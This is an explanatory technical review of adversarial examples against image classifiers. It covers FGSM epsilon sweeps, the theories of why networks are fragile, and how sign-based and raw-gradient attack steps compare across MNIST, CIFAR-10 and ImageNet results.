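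In a two-class linear model, the smallest ε that changes a correct prediction is the true class's lead in logits divided by ‖*w*‖₁. With 784 weights of size 0.05, ‖*w*‖₁ is 39.2. Ignoring clipping, the prediction changes at ε = 0.056 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, at ε = 0.117 if the probability is 0.99, and at ε = 0.176 if it is 0.999. A well-trained network is very confident about most digits, which probably explains why its accuracy falls so little as ε rises from 0 to 0.05.

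Inkawhich writes that accuracy falls to chance level, 10% for ten classes, at an epsilon between 0.25 and 0.30, but the printed accuracy at 0.30 is 16.5%, so the comment probably dates from an earlier run. Accuracy can fall below chance, even to zero, because the attack pushes the network away from the right answer instead of making it guess.

### The 2014 error rates

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reported results at single values of ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with ten classes) misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Inkawhich's network misclassified 67.5% at the same ε. Robustness to FGSM varies a lot between undefended classifiers, even on the same digits.

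On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this ε to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to images on the 0 to 1 scale, so the step was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε continuously for a single image of a 4 and plotted a maxout network's logits for all ten classes. The logits changed in nearly straight segments. The network labelled the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original. Farther out, the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε and the predictions became very extreme. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny, scattered pockets. If most digits behave like this one, a digit that is misclassified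 at one ε stays misclassified as ε grows, which was an assumption behind the reading of the MNIST table. But this is one image and one network, and results on ImageNet look quite different.

### The flat stretch on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied ε from 2 to 128 brightness levels out of 255 on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, using all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest ε, stayed at about that level until ε = 32, and then fell slowly to almost zero at 128.

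Their explanation is that FGSM adds noise in proportion to ε, and at high values the noise makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. This accounts for the end of the curve but not for the flat part between ε = 2 and ε = 32, where the attack hardly improves although ε grows sixteenfold.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin and colleagues, gives exact figures for several attacks on undefended Inception v3 networks. The FGSM row comes from a network that was trained less than the others, so small differences between that row and the rest mean little.

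| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step, raising the true label's loss (FGSM) | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One sign step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps, raising the true label's loss | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

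The flat stretch reflects a weakness of FGSM, not the robustness of a third of the images. In the last row, repeated steps towards the least likely class at ε = 16 find a misclassified version of more than 99% of the images, within the same limit as FGSM.

### How a long step can overshoot

The sign step uses the gradient of the loss at the clean image and keeps the same direction even if the gradient changes along the way.

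Suppose the true class's logit is 2 above the highest other logit, and this margin shrinks by 40 per unit of ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.05 and −2 at ε = 0.10. Now suppose that at ε = 0.10 the step enters a region where other ReLU units are active, and the margin begins to grow by 30 per unit. It returns to zero at ε ≈ 0.167 and reaches 1 at ε = 0.20. FGSM therefore fools this classifier at ε = 0.10 but not at ε = 0.20.

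A perfect attack could never behave like this. Every change that is allowed at ε = 0.10 is also allowed at ε = 0.20, so the worst case within the limit can only get worse as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises with ε, by more than sampling error, the attack is failing to find mistakes that exist. The one-step attack on the least likely class does this in the table, where accuracy goes from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. On 50,000 images that is about 1,150 more correct answers, far too many to be chance. (Curves for defended models can rise for other reasons as well.)

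Networks seem to behave less linearly in the direction of the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces of a network's function along straight lines from an image and found significantly more in the FGSM direction than in random directions. More pieces mean more places where the slope can change, although many of the changes may be slight.

Overshoot can't fully explain the ImageNet results, though. At ε = 16, the repeated attack on the true label's loss takes 20 steps of one brightness level each, and it still levels off at about 26%. Something other than step length must protect those images, and it doesn't stop an attack that aims at the least likely class.

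One way to correct for overshoot is to keep the direction of the sign step and try several lengths up to ε, counting an image as misclassified if any length succeeds. This requires only one gradient per image and one forward pass per length. Accuracy then cannot rise with ε, provided that the lengths tried at each larger ε include all those tried at smaller ones. The method also estimates the smallest successful ε for each image, which is more informative than accuracy at a single ε.

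### Choosing epsilon

The customary values come from different arguments, and the largest is about ten times the smallest.

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that. For MNIST they allowed a much larger epsilon, 0.25, because each pixel essentially records only ink or no ink. Later experiments that go up to 0.3 rely on the same reasoning. The hard upper limit is 0.5, where an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey, and no classifier could be expected to label the result correctly.

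Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call 8/255, or 0.031, the most common limit for CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues were already using it in 2017. For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16/255 or less after their sweep, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks already cause plenty of mistakes.

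None of these values carries over to another dataset. On Inkawhich's MNIST network, ε = 8/255 would lower accuracy by less than 2.4 percentage points, since even 0.05 lowers it by no more than that. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 is too large to be a useful test. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a ResNet50 (a widely used image network) with 100 steps of targeted PGD. Its accuracy was 94.1% on clean images, 66.5% at ε = 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255, and 0.7% at both 5/255 and 8/255. Comparing two undefended CIFAR-10 networks under a strong attack therefore requires values of ε around 1/255 or 2/255, where the accuracies still differ.

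Visibility also depends on the images. In Inkawhich's examples, the noise starts to show at ε = 0.15 and is obvious at 0.30, though people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, 0.15 would be about 38 levels, more than twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose. Tests with visible noise still measure how well a classifier handles noise designed to fool it, but not whether someone could attack it unnoticed.

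### Reporting epsilon and accuracy

Mistakes in pixel scaling can greatly change a result. If someone ran the MNIST sweep without first undoing the normalization, an ε of 0.30 would move each pixel by only 0.092 on the 0 to 1 scale. Based on the table, accuracy would be about 91% instead of 16.5%.

Mixing up the 0 to 1 and 0 to 255 scales causes even larger errors. An ε of 8 on images that run from 0 to 1 turns every pixel with a non-zero derivative pure black or pure white. An ε of 0.031 on images that run from 0 to 255 changes each pixel by only about a thirtieth of a brightness level, and rounding removes that change if the program saves the image in 8 bits. Comparing the largest pixel change in the finished image, in brightness levels, with the intended ε is a good way to catch either mistake.

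Sweeps should include ε = 0, as Inkawhich advises, because accuracy under attack also counts the network's original errors, and the clean accuracy shows how many there were. On MNIST this makes almost no difference. At ε = 0.30 the network still classifies 1,654 digits correctly, which is 16.5% of all digits and 16.8% of those it classified correctly when clean. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where the FGSM accuracy of 36.7% at ε = 16 corresponds to nearly 48% of the images that the same network classified correctly when clean, assuming that the attack corrects hardly any errors by accident. It would be accurate to say either that the network misclassifies 63% of all images under attack or that the attack causes errors on 52% of the images it originally classified correctly.

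The number of test images matters too. For the photograph experiments, Kurakin and colleagues drew a new random set of 102 images for each attack and ε. The same network's accuracy on the clean digital images ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across these sets. Its accuracy on digital FGSM images was 35.3%, 33.3%, 30.4% and 36.3% as ε rose from 2 to 16. The final increase is not evidence of overshoot, because the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way with 102 images, compared with about 0.4 with 50,000.

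Finally, a sweep needs random noise as a control. Without it, it is hard to tell whether the classifier fails because the perturbation follows the gradient or because the image is noisy. The fairest control adds +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, so that the noise has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as the FGSM perturbation, apart from clipping. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has the same limit per pixel but only 58% of the ℓ2 norm, so it is a weaker control. At small ε the control should have almost no effect, since the effects of random signs largely cancel. At ε = 128 on ImageNet, where the noise ruins the image, it might do nearly as much damage as FGSM, and the attack's success would then be weak evidence that following the gradient matters.

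### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because they are linear over wide ranges, which makes training easier. A network made of such units may therefore respond to a small perturbation much as a linear model does. When Szegedy and colleagues first found adversarial examples in 2013, people had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear or had overfitted their training data.

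FGSM assumes that the loss is linear, so its success supports the view that linearity makes classifiers vulnerable. The failure of linear models, which have no hidden layers, also supports this view. A logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s has an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on attacked digits at ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why different models give an attacked image the same wrong label. If every network resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, the networks should make similar mistakes. They attacked a deep maxout network and passed the resulting digits to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network recognises a class only near a stored centre, and its response fades with distance instead of growing linearly. Among the digits that fooled the maxout network,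 the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%.

Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When both models in a pair were wrong, softmax agreed with maxout 84.6% of the time and the RBF network agreed with maxout 54.3% of the time. Guessing evenly among nine wrong labels would give 11%. The order of the results fits the linear explanation, but 54.3% is high for a model that should not behave linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component, since it also matches the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time, but they don't claim that linearity explains every shared mistake. Some of the agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, and almost any model that misclassifies a 4 will label it a 9.

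The RBF network also had an error rate of 55.4% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Unlike the other models, it had low confidence in its mistakes, averaging 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The models differed in a similar way on random noise images, which belong to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues counted any class probability above 0.5 on these images as an error. The maxout network made an error on 98.35% of them, the softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. The linear models' confidence is expected, because a linear score grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version that resisted attack had a high training error.

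Two further experiments tested other explanations for adversarial examples. The first tested whether they come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, still misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. The second tested whether a model that learns what real digits look like would resist the attack. One such generative model, with an error rate of 0.88% on clean digits, misclassified 97.5% at ε = 0.25.

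### Evidence for and against linearity since 2014

Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear explanation does not easily account for the success of repeated attacks. If the loss were linear over the allowed region, one sign step would be optimal and PGD could not improve on it. On ImageNet, however, PGD lowers accuracy from 29.5% to 0.7% for the least likely class at ε = 16.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* goes further and concludes that its count of linear pieces falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The assumption is false if it means that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. But a curve made of many short segments can still be almost straight. The explanation requires only that the slope stay roughly the same, and the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them. The trace of the digit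 4 also has bends, and the sign step still works on that digit.

The case for linearity is better for small steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term seemed to dominate for perturbations too small to notice. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step changes the sign with probability at least 95%, and the length of the step does not grow with the size of the input.

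The proof rests on three facts that hold with high probability for large inputs:

- The output is at most some constant *a* in size.
- The gradient has a length of at least some constant *C*.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* of the input, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

The slope therefore stays at 2*C*/3 or steeper along a step of length 2*a*/*C* against the gradient. A positive output falls by at least 2*a*/*C* × 2*C*/3 = 4*a*/3, which is more than *a*, so it becomes negative. If the output is negative, the step goes the other way. The third fact is a simple case of the linear explanation, because the nonlinear network's gradient hardly changes over the distance that the attack needs.

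A change of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by 0.018, or about 4.6 brightness levels. This figure illustrates scale but is not a prediction, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes plain ReLU. The more serious limitation is that it covers only networks with random weights. Training can change the gradient a great deal, and the ImageNet results suggest that it does.

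The theorem still helps us judge the rival explanations. A random network has learned nothing from data, yet a tiny gradient step still changes its classification. So adversarial examples do not require a flaw in the training data or a badly learned boundary, although either could make them worse.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed one of the main rival explanations of adversarial examples in 2016. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it lies close to the data along directions where the data hardly vary.

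Suppose images have two features. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second stays within 0.01 of zero in both. The boundary *x*₁ = 0 separates the classes, and an attacker needs ε = 1 to move a point across it. The boundary *x*₁ + 20*x*₂ = 0 separates them just as well, because 20*x*₂ is at most 0.2 in magnitude. But a sign step can change *x*₁ + 20*x*₂ by 21ε, so it reaches this boundary from the point (1, 0) at ε = 0.048. Test accuracy is 100% in both cases, and nothing in the training data shows that the second boundary is about twenty times more fragile.

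Both boundaries are straight, so this account does not depend on nonlinearity. Tanay and Griffin attribute a linear model's fragility to the angle of its boundary, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to the number of features. The two explanations are partly compatible, because an image with more pixels usually has more directions in which natural images barely vary and the boundary can tilt.

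### Predictive but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data that really do predict the label but that a small change can destroy or create. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy. On this view, an attack that makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as a frog adds real evidence for "frog" that people can't see.

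Their best-known experiment tests this by training on images that look mislabelled. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10:

1. Take each training image and choose a wrong target label for it.
2. Use targeted PGD to change the image slightly, until an undefended network gives it the target label.
3. Store the changed image with the *target* label, so that what looks like a dog is now a "frog".
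4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

With random target labels, the new network scored 62.0%. It would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10% if the perturbations were meaningless noise. In a harder version, the target for each class was the next class in the list, so all dogs were labeled "frogs". The new network scored 33.4%, whereas a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every real dog a frog and score close to zero. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary frogs.

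This is strong evidence that such patterns exist and that some attacks use them, but not that all do. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 how to build adversarial images that fool one network while a set of identically trained networks still labels them correctly. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this experiment. Networks trained on those images, with the target labels, scored 11.3% and 7.8% on the clean test set, so the perturbations contained nothing useful for classifying clean images. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of the images returned to their original label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the target label.

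There are at least two kinds of adversarial example, and Crawford and colleagues found that ε largely determines which kind an attack produces. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average prediction of four other networks with the same design but different random starts. They divided that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a value near 0 means the attack exploits a blind spot of one network, which they call a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10 on an undefended ResNet50.

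| ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Accuracy is the same at 5/255 and 8/255, but the successful attacks differ in kind. At the customary ε of 8/255, nearly all of them exploit patterns that other networks share, so studies that use only this value will miss the other kind, bugs. The 0.10 cut-off between the two kinds is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a gradual transition between them. They also used PGD throughout, and a single sign step might produce a different mixture.

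The two weaknesses respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With SAM, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255. This difference would be hard to explain if all adversarial examples had one cause.

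Evidence for fragile patterns isn't evidence against linearity, or vice versa, because the two explain different things. Fragile patterns explain why the gradient points where it does and why other networks misclassify the same image, while linearity explains how a change too small to see can have such a large effect once the attacker knows the direction.

### Work on the cause in 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers look for the cause in superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few concepts at once, but an attacker can activate many. If a concept overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising the activation of each of those by 0.05 adds 0.25 to its own. Small effects add up across concepts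 in the network's internal representation, just as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has hidden units, makes the network vulnerable to attack. Their toy networks compressed 100 concepts into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Such networks pack in more concepts when each is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis varied this rarity and attacked with a single ℓ2 gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where pairs of concepts shared one line in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so causation also ran from robustness to superposition.

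In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into distinct concepts, on several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training could also simplify a network's activity in other ways. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, but acknowledge that they can't test this by varying superposition in a real network.

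Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue more modestly that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it. They trained small linear networks with fewer hidden units than classes and calculated the best ℓ2 attack from the weights. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with about zero for random directions. This match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two logits is the calculated attack, so any gradient method should end up close to it. Their result on transfer is more informative. As the arrangement of concepts in two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision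 transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets.

Salvatore and colleagues instead measure how large a region of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. To sample the region for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives "cat" a probability above 0.9. From many such samples, they estimate the region's dimension, which is the number of independent directions it extends in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the method. If every class's region extends in nearly every direction, every image lies close to every class, and a small step will reach a wrong one. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

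The method itself probably produces part of this correlation. The search starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a very short move, so the end points are still spread almost as widely as the noise. A high dimension and a short distance to the class would then both measure the same weakness, and neither could explain the other. The samples are harder to explain this way. The undefended network's samples look like noise for every class. For the most robust networks, in the few classes with the smallest regions, the search turned random noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

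## Experiments that replace the sign with the raw gradient in one step

If the only limit is on the change to each pixel, the sign step raises a linear loss as much as possible. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) repeats the usual criticism that the step discards the gradient's magnitudes and so may not produce the best adversarial example. This criticism is weak under a per-pixel limit, but it matters more if the attacker wants a perturbation that is short in ℓ2 or hard for people to see.

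A sign step adds as much noise to the plain background of a picture as to the object, and the noise becomes visible as ε grows. A raw-gradient step changes pixels with large derivatives the most, so it might fool the classifier while leaving the background clean. Researchers have tested this idea since 2016, but some compared steps of very different sizes.

### The smallest step that succeeds

Rozsa and colleagues compared the two steps on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using MNIST digits. Instead of choosing an ε, they looked for the smallest step in each direction that changed the label:

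1. Compute the input gradient on the clean digit, and use either the gradient itself or its signs as the direction.
2. Move along that direction in steps of increasing size until the label changes.
3. Run a binary search over the last stretch to find the smallest change that works.

The search scales the gradient as much as necessary, so the gradient's original length makes no difference. The comparison is therefore between the sizes of two perturbations that each barely succeed.

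The sign step succeeded with a clearly smaller ℓ∞ perturbation, as the theory predicts. But the raw-gradient step did better on the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), which Rozsa and colleagues designed to match human perception more closely than ℓ2 or ℓ∞. PASS first aligns the two images so that a small shift or rotation doesn't lower the score. It then computes their structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in windows of 11 × 11 pixels and averages the results, giving 1 for identical images.

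SSIM is very sensitive to noise in blank areas. If a sign step of 10 brightness levels raises half the pixels in a black window to 10, while clipping holds the other half at 0, the window's score falls from 1 to about 0.14 with the usual SSIM constants. A raw-gradient step may leave the same window unchanged, because Rozsa and colleagues kept every pixel at a whole brightness level, which erases small enough changes. Most of an MNIST image is black, so SSIM probably favours the raw gradient more on MNIST than on busy photographs. People do notice speckle on a black background, so this sensitivity isn't a flaw in itself.

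Replacing the direction by its signs also lowered PASS considerably when the direction wasn't the gradient of the loss. Rozsa and colleagues showed this with their "hot/cold" method, which computes a direction that weakens the network's response for the original class and strengthens it for a chosen one.

The advantage was less clear on photographs. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) reports attacks on eight ImageNet networks, using 10,000 images that all eight classified correctly. The raw-gradient perturbations were again much larger in ℓ∞ norm, and their PASS scores were comparable to or better than those of the sign step.

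One of their examples shows how concentrated a raw-gradient step can be. The attack made the network VGG-16 mislabel a tiger shark with a change whose ℓ∞ size was one brightness level and whose ℓ2 size was 15.84 levels. Since no number changed by more than one level, and 15.84² is 251, the attack changed only 251 of the image's 150,528 numbers. A sign step of one level would change nearly all of them and have an ℓ2 size of about 388. Fooling another network, ResNet-152, on the same photograph required a much larger change, with an ℓ∞ size of 9 and an ℓ2 size of 166.

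### Training on sign and raw-gradient examples

Rozsa and colleagues also used their perturbed digits as training data. They fine-tuned three LeNets three times each on every kind of example, then tested the resulting networks on the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits and on 70,000 perturbed ones.

| Fine-tuned on | Error on clean digits | Error on perturbed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.937% | 64.2% |
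| Sign examples (FGSM) | 0.790% | 31.1% |
| Raw-gradient examples | 0.697% | 29.6% |
| Hot/cold examples, signs only | 0.733% | 29.3% |
| Hot/cold examples | 0.723% | 21.5% |

(The hot/cold rows use the five most similar wrong classes for each digit.)

Both kinds of example help a lot, but the difference between them is small. An error of 0.697% instead of 0.790% means about nine more correct digits out of 10,000. That gap could easily be chance, because the results of the networks trained on sign examples varied by 0.122 percentage points around their average.

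The perturbed digits are also a biased test, because only two of their fourteen equally common kinds of perturbation use the sign. A network trained on sign-free examples is therefore tested mostly on familiar perturbations. Eleven of the fourteen kinds are sign-free hot/cold perturbations, which may explain much of the larger gap between the two hot/cold rows. Separate error rates for each kind would have shown whether they do.

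### Comparing the steps at equal epsilon

Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient on the Performance of CNN*, compared the sign step and the raw-gradient step at the same ε. Their sign-free attack adds ε·*g* to the image, where *g* is the unnormalised gradient. They attacked AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and the deeper ResNet-18, both undefended. The table gives accuracy under attack at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.30, the smallest and largest values in their tables of attack results.

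| Network and images | Clean | Sign, ε = 0.05 | Raw, ε = 0.05 | Sign, ε = 0.30 | Raw, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 0.2% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.2% | 84.6% | 97.0% | 7.3% | 95.2% |
| AlexNet, Fashion-MNIST | 87.6% | 36.3% | 81.7% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.4% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 6.0% | 73.7% |
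| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 93.5% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

On AlexNet the sign step does far more damage. On ResNet-18 the two attacks nearly coincide for CIFAR-10, though not for MNIST.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an attack without the sign succeeds and stays imperceptible, while FGSM needs visible noise. They observe that a picture of the gradient shows the edges of the digit, whereas a picture of its signs looks like random noise. This difference could plausibly make raw-gradient noise harder to see. But they support the claim of imperceptibility only with example images, not with a perceptual score or a test on viewers. Some of the example digits have an ε of 2.0 or more. On the 0 to 1 scale of the paper's equations, a sign step that large would turn nearly every pixel pure black or white, so the examples probably use a different scale.

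The main problem is that the two methods perturb the image by different amounts at the same ε, because the raw step moves each pixel by ε times its derivative. With the tiny MNIST derivatives that Liu and Tsang report, even an ε of 0.30 changes most pixels by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. Noise that weak would be invisible in any direction and would hardly affect the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues report no perturbation norms, so a smaller step could explain why the raw attack on AlexNet is both harder to see and weaker.

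The experiments also don't test the sign step at a small ε. The smallest value, 0.05, is about 13 brightness levels and already reduces AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.30 adds much visible noise but causes almost no further errors. To match the 26.4% accuracy under the raw-gradient attack, the sign step would need an ε below 0.05, and its noise might then be invisible too.

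On Fashion-MNIST, the raw step needs a multiplier of 0.9 to lower AlexNet's accuracy to 24.2%. Interpolating between the sign results at 0.05 and 0.10 suggests that FGSM reaches the same accuracy at an ε of about 0.07. It would be useful to compare how soon people notice these two perturbations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The ResNet-18 result suggests that not all the raw steps were very short. With a multiplier of 0.05, the raw attack cuts the model's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.4% to 4.0%. The longest gradient AI Village measured on its CIFAR-10 images was 0.003, which would give a step of length 0.00015, too short to change any pixel of an 8-bit image. ResNet-18's gradients must have been much longer, or the code must have rescaled them in a way the equation leaves out.

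Accuracy also rises again with ε on ResNet-18. Under the sign step, it rises from 1.9% at ε = 0.05 to 3.2% at 0.30 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.9% at 0.10 to 2.4% at 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST. Under the raw step, it rises from 2.5% at 0.15 to 3.7% at 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST. With 10,000 test images, these increases are too large to be chance, so both steps seem to overshoot. A raw step has to be fairly long to overshoot, which is another reason to know its actual size before calling it imperceptible.

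### Opposite readings of the same tables

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites Agarwal and colleagues for the claim that gradient magnitude alone cannot produce a successful FGSM attack. Agarwal and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their tables. Neither interpretation accounts for the difference in step size.

Yang and colleagues accounted for the small size of input gradients by searching over multipliers from 1 to more than 30,000, whereas the largest multiplier in Agarwal and colleagues' tables is 0.30. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and allowed no pixel to change by more than 8/255. After the first step of a seven-step attack, the network's accuracy was 58.7% with the raw gradient and 65.5% with the sign.

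This result shows that a long enough raw step can do real damage, even against a defended network. It doesn't show that the raw gradient beats FGSM at equal ℓ∞ size, because the sign attack began at a random point inside the allowed region, while the raw attack began at the clean image. After one step, only 31.7% of the sign attack's pixels had reached the limit, whereas an FGSM step of 8/255 from the clean image would take nearly all of them there.

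### The winner changes with the norm

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked them with a sign step, an ℓ2-normalised step, and a raw gradient divided by its largest component. They also measured how much each attack changed the images after clipping, so the steps can be compared at similar measured sizes.

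The table compares the sign step with the raw gradient divided by its largest component, on an undefended network that classifies 89.3% of clean digits correctly. The first three rows and the last three use the same raw attacks and differ only in the sign attacks.

| Roughly equal in | Size, sign | Size, raw | Accuracy, sign | Accuracy, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.029 | 66.1% | 83.8% |
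| ℓ∞ | 0.063 | 0.057 | 29.6% | 76.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.125 | 0.114 | 3.8% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.335 | 0.324 | 80.6% | 76.6% |
| ℓ2 | 0.666 | 0.645 | 66.1% | 51.4% |

The sign step is much stronger than the raw step at equal ℓ∞ size. At nearly equal ℓ2 size the raw step is stronger, even though it is slightly shorter in every pair. The linear calculation predicts both results. In the last row, the raw step gains its advantage by moving some pixels much further, with an ℓ∞ size of 0.114 compared with 0.031 for the sign step.

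The matches are approximate, because the paper gives one average size per attack and ε and doesn't separate the undefended networks from the defended ones. The networks are also small and poorly trained by MNIST standards. But the differences in the ℓ∞ rows are far too large for these details to explain, and the raw step does better in every ℓ2 row, by a growing margin.

Ismalej and colleagues warn that tests at the same nominal ε are not equally difficult. At ε = 8/255, the sign step lowers the undefended network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, while the raw gradient divided by its largest component lowers it by less than 6. They suggest that future work match attacks by the size of the applied perturbation. They didn't measure visibility, so their results don't show whether a raw step of equal strength is harder to see.

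### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair one-step comparison has to separate the direction of the step from its size. The following procedure does that:

1. Compute one gradient per image at the clean input, and build both steps from it.
2. Scale the raw step so that both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size, and record accuracy under attack.
3. Scale it again so that both have the same ℓ2 size, and record accuracy again.
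4. Scale it a third time so that both images get the same score on a perceptual measure such as PASS, or look equally altered to human viewers.
5. Report the ℓ∞ size, ℓ2 size and perceptual score of every attack, whichever one the scaling held equal.

Matching only the ℓ∞ size or only the ℓ2 size almost decides the result in advance. The perceptual match is the most informative test of the claim that raw-gradient noise is less visible, because no simple formula predicts its outcome. It is also the hardest to do well, since a measure such as SSIM can react strongly to noise on a blank background. Scores from two different measures, or from people, would be more convincing than PASS alone.

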